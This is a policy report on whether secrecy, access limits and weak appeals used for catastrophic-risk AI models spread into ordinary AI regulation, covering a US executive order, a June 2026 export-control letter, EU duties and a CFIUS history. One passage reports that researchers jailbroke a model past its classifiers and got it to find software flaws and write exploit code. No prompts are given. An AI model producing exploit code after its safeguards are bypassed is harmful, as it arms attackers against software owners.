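# Do special procedures for catastrophic-risk AI spread into ordinary AI regulation?

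## What a special procedure is and what would count as spread

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence through ordinary administrative law. An agency publishes a rule after hearing from the people the rule would affect, and a company that an agency rules against learns the reasons and can go to court. Some governments have begun to use classified tests, limits on who may use a model and weak rights of appeal for a small class of AI models that officials think could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. It is unclear whether these procedures will stay limited to those models or spread to AI that poses no comparable danger.

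The answer affects people who never use an advanced model. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications needs to know what standard the software must meet. An applicant rejected by the software benefits if outsiders can check it for bias. Both rely on procedures that officials might reasonably waive for a model that can break into a power company's network.

### What normal procedure gives

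In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells a résumé-ranking tool in an EU country, and in 2028 a national regulator suspects that the tool marks women down. The fault is realistic, since Amazon gave up on automating its hiring in 2015 after finding that its system excluded women because it had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025). The example is set in 2028 because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

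The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the following steps from the EU's AI Act. If the regulator has sufficient reason to think that the tool threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the tool against the Act's requirements. If the tool fails, the regulator orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A firm that does nothing faces a provisional ban. The regulator must then notify the Commission and the other member states and include the firm's arguments in the notice.

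Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product safety enforcement, sets out the firm's protections. The order must state its exact grounds, and the regulator must tell the firm what remedies national law offers and how long it has to use them. The firm gets at least 10 working days to make its case before the regulator issues the order. In an emergency the regulator may act first, but it must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Ordinary law therefore already allows fast orders, so a fast order is not by itself a special procedure.

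Broader principles underlie these rules. An article of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) guarantees the rights to be heard, to see one's own file and to be given reasons. It covers only the EU's own institutions, but Kawka, in *The Principle of Good Administration*, explains that a general principle of EU law places similar duties on national authorities.

In the United States, the baseline is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. To make a new rule, an agency publishes a notice, takes written comments, explains the final rule's basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The Freedom of Information Act, part of the same body of law, lets the public request agency records. Anyone wronged by agency action has a right to judicial review (U.S. Code, 2019), and courts must set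 aside action that is arbitrary or capricious (U.S. Code, *Scope of review*, 2011).

Normal procedure often includes less than that outline suggests. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, points out in *Administrative Procedure Act* that the Act prescribes "virtually no procedures" for informal adjudication, which covers most government decisions about individual parties. The Act's rulemaking requirements also exclude military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency can skip public comment for "good cause". So a firm that gets no hearing from a US agency may have been treated like everyone else. It makes sense to compare the procedure it received with what the same agency would give a similar party in a case without exceptional danger.

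A procedure can also be severe without being special. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the agency's approval process deeply flawed. Cato still acknowledges that the agency gives technical grounds for its decisions, provides due process and is subject to congressional oversight. It complains that the White House offered none of these safeguards when it restricted advanced AI models in the summer of 2026.

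### Three ways to lower the standard

A special procedure is a rule that lowers the usual standard of openness, access or appeal because officials think its subject is exceptionally dangerous. A government can lower one of these standards without lowering the other two.

Relaxed transparency is permission to keep rules, test results or reasons from the public or from the regulated party. For example, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. It calls for a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models", though agencies may share assessments with developers as appropriate. If the résumé regulator worked the same way, the firm would learn that its tool had failed a test, and perhaps nothing else. It would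 have to guess at a repair because it could not tell whether the fault was in the training data, the scoring or the test itself. Ordinary US law strongly favors disclosure. Under the U.S. Code, an agency cannot hold people to a rule that it should have published and did not, unless they had actual and timely notice of it.

Restricted access means limits on who may use, study or test a model. Under such limits, only approved employers could run the résumé tool, and only approved laboratories could examine it. This would mostly hurt job applicants, because outsiders have found many of the known faults in everyday systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists several cases. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white ones. A 2021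 study found that a sepsis predictor in use at hundreds of hospitals missed two-thirds of cases. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who would probably not be on a list of approved testers, got consistently high scores from a hiring tool while reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

Reduced appeal rights mean that an affected party gets less notice, fewer reasons or narrower court review than usual. US export control is the standard example. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts most functions under the Export Controls Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, adjudication and judicial review. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS described licensing decisions under it as "final and unreviewable". In the résumé case, the firm would have to pull its product and would have no ordinary way to ask a judge whether the regulator had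 misread the results. A company with only one product could close before anyone discovered a mistake.

The EU has not taken this last step for advanced models. Article 94 of the AI Act, in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, extends the Article 18 rights, with any necessary adjustments, to providers of general-purpose models. The maker of a very powerful model can therefore demand a hearing and reasons, just as the résumé firm can, so the EU has no lower standard on this point that could spread.

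### Why the most dangerous models get different treatment

Ordinary AI regulation covers everyday uses such as hiring, credit, medicine and consumer products, under normal administrative procedure. Catastrophic-risk AI means models that officials or researchers think could contribute to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. In May 2025 the California committee contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier risks, which it called speculative and remote for now. By July 2026 frontier risks looked less speculative and remote. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cited a case in which the US government had made the developer Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

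A system built for one task is also technically easier to evaluate than a general-purpose model, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. An evaluator can compare the single-task system's predictions with known outcomes, and a second evaluator can repeat the comparison. A general-purpose model has no single task to check it against. Regulators who want one rule for the whole model tend to use features such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for most harms.

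The same authors note that people also use general-purpose models for hiring and lending. One product can therefore combine an ordinary use with a catastrophic-risk capability. Suppose the résumé tool runs on a covered frontier model. If the government restricts that model because of what it can do to computer networks, the restriction hurts the firm but still addresses the original danger. If the government keeps secret how it judges the tool's treatment of women, that secrecy is unrelated to the original danger.

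Regulators can have good reasons for secrecy. A published test of a model's hacking ability might show attackers what to look for, and developers could train their models to pass it without making them safer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives a precedent from nuclear physics. Around 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back papers that could have helped Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Open publication, which normally corrects scientific errors, would have corrected theirs.

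The case for speed is that ordinary rulemaking can take too long. Mark and Scher, who favor strict controls on dangerous AI, describe the stages of a significant US regulation. White House review of the proposed rule can take up to 90 days. Public comment takes another 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and review of the final version can take 90 more. If both reviews run to their limits, the total is between 210 and 360 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. A rule about model capabilities could be out of date by the time it was issued. Waiting for better evidence may also leave no time to act, while acting early may impose unnecessary burdens. The California committee calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the *International AI Safety Report*.

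These arguments support keeping some tests secret and making some decisions quickly, but they give much less support for removing appeals. Mark and Scher themselves expect that, if courts treat AI models as protected speech, a licensing scheme will probably need clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden of proof on the government.

Hardly any of this applies to the résumé tool. Publishing a bias test doesn't help attackers, though vendors might try to game it, and allowing ten working days for a hearing delays the remedy by about two weeks. The harm may still be grave. The California committee cites a 2019 study of a health care system that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. "Ordinary" refers to the kind of danger and the procedure that suits it, and ordinary AI can hurt a great many people.

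### A test for spread

Spread is the use of a special procedure on cases that lack the danger that justified it. A secrecy rule for hiring tools would look like spread if it appeared a few years after a secrecy rule for frontier models, but the resemblance would prove little. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. Departure: the procedure gives less openness, access or appeal than the normal standard.
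2. Extension: officials or legislators later apply it to new cases.
3. Missing danger: the new cases lack the danger that justified the procedure in the first place.
4. Causation: the earlier regime helped bring about the extension.

An invented example meets all four. A legislature allows a regulator to withhold test results from frontier developers because the results could help someone plan a cyberattack. Three years later, the legislature drafts a law on hiring software and copies the clause because it is already in law. The résumé firm then cannot find out why its tool failed.

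Departure and extension are much easier to check than missing danger because they usually show up in legal texts and their dates. Checking for missing danger requires knowing what the original danger was and how officials measured it, and if the threshold is classified, part of that is secret. Outsiders may see a new model restricted without being able to tell whether it crossed the old threshold or officials changed the threshold.

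Showing that the earlier regime helped cause the later rule takes the most argument. Good evidence would be a later law that reuses the earlier wording, an official who cites the earlier regime as a precedent, or an agency that uses the same legal power on a new target. The order of events is weak evidence, since the later rule can have unrelated causes. The earlier regime can be one cause among several, as long as it made the later rule easier to draft or defend, or gave officials a power they would otherwise have lacked.

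Several familiar developments look like spread but don't meet the test for it. For example, suppose three models meet the threshold for a classified review this year and thirty meet it next year, because developers have built more models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. Some companies must now deal with the review for the first time. But all thirty models have the danger that justified the review, and spread requires that the procedure be applied where that danger is missing. It would count as spread if officials had lowered the threshold to catch weaker models.

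Two regulators can also arrive at the same rule independently. A medical regulator might keep a manufacturer's test data confidential to protect trade secrets, while a security agency keeps its own test data secret to protect computer networks. Trade-secret confidentiality is much older than frontier AI, and the EU Charter makes the right to see one's file subject to respect for "professional and business secrecy". Even if the two rules have nearly identical wording, one didn't cause the other unless there is some link between the two decisions.

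A good safety rule that other regulators adopt on its merits is easy to mistake for spread. Suppose frontier developers have to report serious incidents and let independent experts test their models, and regulators of medical or hiring software then impose the same duties. The frontier regime may well have been the cause, and the new cases may carry no catastrophic danger. But these duties do not depart from the normal standard, because they give the public more information and take away nobody's right to appeal. Borrowing a secrecy rule would count as spread, even if the rule is sensible. For example, a regulator might copy the frontier regime's practice of hiding test questions so that vendors of hiring software cannot train their products to pass. That might be a good idea, provided that a firm that failed could still find out why and challenge the result.

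## Special procedures now applied to the most dangerous AI models

The United States and the European Union both have separate rules for the most capable AI models, but only the US has moved far from its usual procedures. US officials have a classified test, a voluntary review with unpublished terms, and an export-control power that they used in June 2026 to take two models off the market. The EU puts heavier duties on the developers of these models and enforces them mostly through its normal procedures.

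### The classified benchmark and the 30-day review

The US test and review come from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set them up. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

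Their first task was to build the classified tests of cyber capability and to decide what result makes a model a covered frontier model. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) interprets this as giving the director the final word on each model. The order contains no procedure for a developer that disagrees.

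The second task was to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public may get the model later than the partners do.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. The disclaimer gives developers limited protection, because under two later clauses agencies keep every power that other laws give them and nobody can enforce the order in court. The order therefore does not stop an agency from demanding a license under a different law, as the Commerce Department did ten days after Trump signed it.

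*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the order. It calls the benchmark a better basis for reviewing models than President Joe Biden's 2023 AI order, because the benchmark can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The Congressional Research Service thinks the review could catch vulnerabilities earlier, but warns that a major developer could decline to take part or that the review could be too short to find the risks.

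### What is known of the unpublished framework

The departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details. It also cites a Politico story in which unnamed sources said that the review would cover only top-tier models from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

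Little more became public during the autumn. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. The public therefore depends on companies to volunteer information about individual reviews. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its publication. After a lawsuit, the government handed over 132 pages of records, but they contained very little information, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation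 framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether a developer may also share a model with a foreign government.

Trump's order gives no specific reason for classifying the benchmark. Hickok, who criticizes the order, gives the obvious reason that adversaries who saw the tests could work out which exploits the government can detect. The Semafor opinion column adds that the review gives the government a head start on capabilities it may want for its own cyber operations. The columnist also suspects there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

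These are good reasons to keep test questions, and perhaps results, secret, but they don't explain why the procedural terms are secret too. Without revealing any tests, the government could say which developers it expects to come forward, how long a review takes and whether a company can contest the outcome. Hickok objects partly to this kind of omission. She points out that officials have no duty to send Congress an unclassified summary and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no role. Smaller companies and outside researchers cannot find out where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently.

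### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

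Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified a number of software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used export control as a last resort (summarized in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

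At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model anywhere, including in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

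The rule allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut them off for everyone. Blocking foreign countries would not have worked, because the rule depended on nationality and immigration status, so an American living in Paris was allowed to use Fable 5 but a French student in Ohio was not. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

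Bloomberg, not the Commerce Department, published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* For the four days before that, lawyers had to guess which law the government was using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identified the right statute but discussed the department's power over weapons of mass destruction, whereas Lutnick had cited a regulation on foreign military intelligence.

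Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

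By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. The government negotiated those terms privately with Anthropic alone, and other developers had no published rule they could check to see whether they had to make the same commitments.

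The seriousness of the jailbreak is still in dispute. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. Fable 5 could still be dangerous, because it is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had warned at launch that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually, so officials could reasonably have treated a narrow one as a sign of broader ones. Without the government's own evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether they did.

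### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick's first letter was an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, privately tells one company that it needs a license for something that did not need one before. The requirement starts at once, without a published rule or public comment. Normally an exporter looks up a product on a published control list, checks whether the destination requires a license and, if so, applies for one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the application alongside Commerce.

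Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about sales to specific customers in China. According to Just Security, broader public rules often follow. A letter makes some sense when the concern is a suspect buyer, because a published rule would give that buyer time to stock up. The Anthropic letter, however, applied to every foreign national in the world.

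One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. This regulation lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial, so a license requirement is close to a ban. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis. But it finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

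The other ground is section 4817 of the U.S. Code, part of the export-control law of 2018. It lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies", and Commerce may begin with interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a license. However, the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. Four House members from both parties raised this in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what authority it had to skip it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

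Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Users of Fable 5 send prompts and receive answers, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own systems on its answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access an export. People can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations don't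 treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the US as an export.

Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. The two analyses informed by the letter are more skeptical, and they seem more convincing on the worldwide scope, because a risk from Chinese military intelligence does not explain why a Canadian paralegal needs a license.

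### What the exemption removes and what remains

Congress made letters like this one hard to challenge. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including all its sections on judicial review. The Administrative Conference of the United States observed that a similar exemption in the previous statute put even the department's general rules beyond court review. Unlike earlier export statutes, the 2018 law has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The exemption therefore does not come up for renewal.

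The exclusion has limits. It does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, so people can still request records, although another part of the export law protects license applications and related information from disclosure. Two stated exceptions also preserve formal hearings for penalties under the export rules and under a related law on foreign boycotts. Anthropic would therefore have had a right to a hearing on the record if it had ignored the letter and Commerce had tried to fine it, but it had no such right because it obeyed.

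The exemption also does not cancel the comment period in section 4817, because the export law itself requires it. But this requirement is hard to enforce, because Congress has made inapplicable the judicial review sections that a company would normally use to ask a court to set aside a decision that skipped a required step.

An affected company can still appeal within the department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives it 45 days to file a written appeal with the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing, must decide "within a reasonable time" and must give written reasons. The decision is final, and the original order stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. In June that official was Jeffrey Kessler, who worked for the man who had signed the letter and who later defended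 it before Congress. The controls lasted 18 days, less than half the filing period.

A company can still sue by claiming that officials went beyond the powers that Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. These claims are harder to win than an ordinary challenge, because it isn't enough to show that a decision was poorly reasoned, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. If the order relied on classified information, the government may show it to the judge without the other side present. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

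### The case for the June order and the case against it

Kessler gave the fullest official defense of the order at a House hearing in July, which S&P Global (2026) reported. He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order and said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, does such assessments. The letter had not gone through interagency review, and he thought it did not need to. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

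The argument for this is reasonable. Fable 5 was already public, the government had a report that the model's safeguards could fail, and (if Sacks is right) Anthropic had refused to act. A rule with a comment period would have taken months, while the power Lutnick used took effect within hours. He stopped using it after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

The critics mostly accept that a government needs some power of this kind. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. The critics object to a power with no published standard, used by an administration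 that was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the July hearing that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

They also argue that the June order changed what "voluntary" means in Executive Order 14409. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted from the start that the testing program would work as compulsory preapproval, and it considered the prediction confirmed on 26 June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global,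 he replied that the bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer did not follow the process in the executive order, and that the industry now knew this. A developer can still legally refuse the review, but after the June order few would assume that refusing has no consequences.

### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has a separate category for very capable models, called general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under the Act's public threshold, a model is presumed to qualify once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, using published criteria such as the number of users. Training compute is a cruder measure than a test of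 hacking ability, but a developer can work out for itself whether the rules apply, which nobody outside the US government can do with the NSA's threshold.

Article 55 lists the extra duties. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice also send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model.

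Most of this material stays with the regulators. Developers must give the AI Office their technical documentation on request, and must report incidents to it and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The public gets a summary of the training data and a list of the models with systemic risk, which the Commission must keep up to date. Companies that follow the code also publish shortened versions of their safety frameworks and model reports where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they may remove sensitive details first. Outside researchers who want to check a company's risk assessment therefore work from an account the company has edited.

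Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security when they handle what developers send them. The same article covers ordinary high-risk systems, including hiring software, so these protections are not special to the most dangerous models. Anyone can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 EU regulation, although the Commission can withhold them to protect public security or commercial interests.

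A developer can contest a designation in several ways. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk despite passing the compute threshold. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and normally has two months to do so. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court can suspend it.

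The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU could in principle do what Lutnick did to Fable 5. The developer would still have a right to a hearing and written reasons under Article 94, though in an emergency the hearing might come after the order.

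The table sets both regimes against the three departures from normal procedure.

| Departure | United States | Official US reason | European Union | Official EU reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed transparency | The benchmark and threshold are classified, the review framework is unpublished, and Commerce sent the June order as a private letter. | National security in general terms; Executive Order 14409 gives no specific reason for classifying the benchmark. | Detailed risk documents stay with regulators, as they do for ordinary high-risk AI. The threshold is public. | Protection of trade secrets, investigations and public security. |
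| Restricted access | Government and developer choose early users together. In June 2026 all foreign nationals needed a license. | Stronger security for critical infrastructure; in June, the risk of spreading the models and of their diversion to foreign military intelligence. | No limit by default, but the Commission can ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall. | Compliance with the Act and control of systemic risks. |
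| Reduced appeal rights | Developers have no claim under the executive order. Export decisions are exempt from ordinary court review, and the internal appeal does not pause them. | Protection of classified evidence in court; section 4821 states no reason for the wider exemption. | No reduction: developers get reasons, a hearing and full court review of fines. | None needed. |

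## Widening the definition of what is dangerous

Officials can extend a special procedure to new cases without changing it, just by deciding that more things are dangerous. The secrecy, limits on access and weak appeals then cover those things too, and the legislature doesn't have to vote on the extension.

The process starts with a trigger for special procedures that is either vague, such as "national security", or technical, such as an amount of computing power. Later, a new worry fits the trigger loosely. Officials act on it, and no judge decides whether it fits, because the affected company cannot get a court to examine their reasoning. When a similar case arises, officials and lawyers treat the earlier decision as a sign of how far the power reaches. Officials who sincerely believed in each new danger could widen a category this way without intending to.

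### Foreign investment screening since 1975

The best-documented example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-chaired group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Its procedure is special in the sense used here because the committee keeps filings confidential and does not publicly explain its decisions, and Congress has barred courts from reviewing the president's finding that a deal threatens national security.

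According to Takiguchi's *Economic Security as National Security*, President Gerald Ford set up the committee in 1975 because of concern about investment by oil-exporting countries. At first it mostly monitored foreign investment. Eichensehr and Hwang's *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* recounts that the first deal the committee reviewed was a Japanese company's planned purchase of a Silicon Valley chipmaker in 1987. A year later Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. The statute did not define national security, and it still doesn't.

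Congress widened the remit several times after that. In 1992 it required investigations of some buyers controlled by foreign governments and told the president to consider America's technological leadership. In 2006 the committee approved a deal that would have let a company owned by the United Arab Emirates run operations at six US ports. The public outcry led to a 2007 law that added critical infrastructure and critical technologies to the list of concerns. The procedure also became harsher. Companies had generally been able to treat an approval as final, but from late 2006 the committee made some approvals conditional on security agreements and reserved the right to reopen a deal if the company broke its agreement.

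The largest expansion was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, known as FIRRMA. Until then the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a US business. Congress added four categories:

- purchases and leases of certain real estate, such as land near sensitive government sites;
- minority stakes that come with inside information or a say in decisions, if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data;
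- changes in an existing investor's rights that could lead to control;
- deals designed to evade review.

FIRRMA also made filing compulsory for some deals, where it had always been voluntary.

By then the concept had stretched to cover a dating app. In 2019 the committee ordered a Beijing company to give up its 60% stake in Grindr. The committee gave no public reason, but press reports speculated that it feared the Chinese government could obtain personal data about American officials. A year later President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to divest Musical.ly, another social media app.

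The committee has also extended its geographical reach. In 2016 President Barack Obama stopped a Chinese fund from buying the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. The regulations then covered a company "only to the extent of its activities in interstate commerce" in the United States. The rules that followed FIRRMA dropped those words. In 2021 the committee halted a Chinese firm's purchase of all of Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker with no American employees, factories or sales. Magnachip was incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York, and lawyers presume this gave the committee jurisdiction. Takiguchi reports that practitioners think the old limit still applies. The parties abandoned the deal, so no court ruled on the question.

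### What the case numbers show

A company can file a full notice, which starts a 45-day review and can lead to a further 45-day investigation. Since 2018, it has also been able to file a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days. The figures below come from the U.S. Treasury Department's *Information Regarding Notices and Presidential Decisions for Covered Transactions* and from the CFIUS annual report published in August 2026.

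| Year | Full notices | Share investigated | Declarations | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 155 | 15% | – | 0 |
| 2012 | 114 | 39% | – | 1 |
| 2015 | 143 | 47% | – | 0 |
| 2017 | 237 | 73% | – | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 49% | 94 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 57% | 154 | 0 |
| 2025 | 207 | 55% | 140 | 2 |

The committee clearly reviews more deals than it did in 2008, and reviews them more closely, but the timing suggests that Congress's wider definition in FIRRMA explains at most part of the growth. Notices rose by two-thirds between 2015 and 2017, before FIRRMA. Takiguchi attributes part of the growth in the 2010s to complicated fund structures and state-directed investment from China. Notices rose again, from 187 in 2020 to 272 in 2021, after FIRRMA's main rules took effect, so the law may explain part of that increase. They have fallen since 2022. According to Steptoe's *Insights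 from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, total filings (notices and declarations) rose to 347 in 2025, the first increase in three years, and declarations accounted for the rise. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) calls overall volume flat, but notes that almost a quarter of notices since 2022 have taken more than 90 days and ended with the companies withdrawing and refiling.

Those repeat filings inflate the count, since one deal can appear as two notices. The new categories also account for less of the count than one might expect. Real estate, the easiest new category to identify in the data, made up 14 of the 347 filings in 2025.

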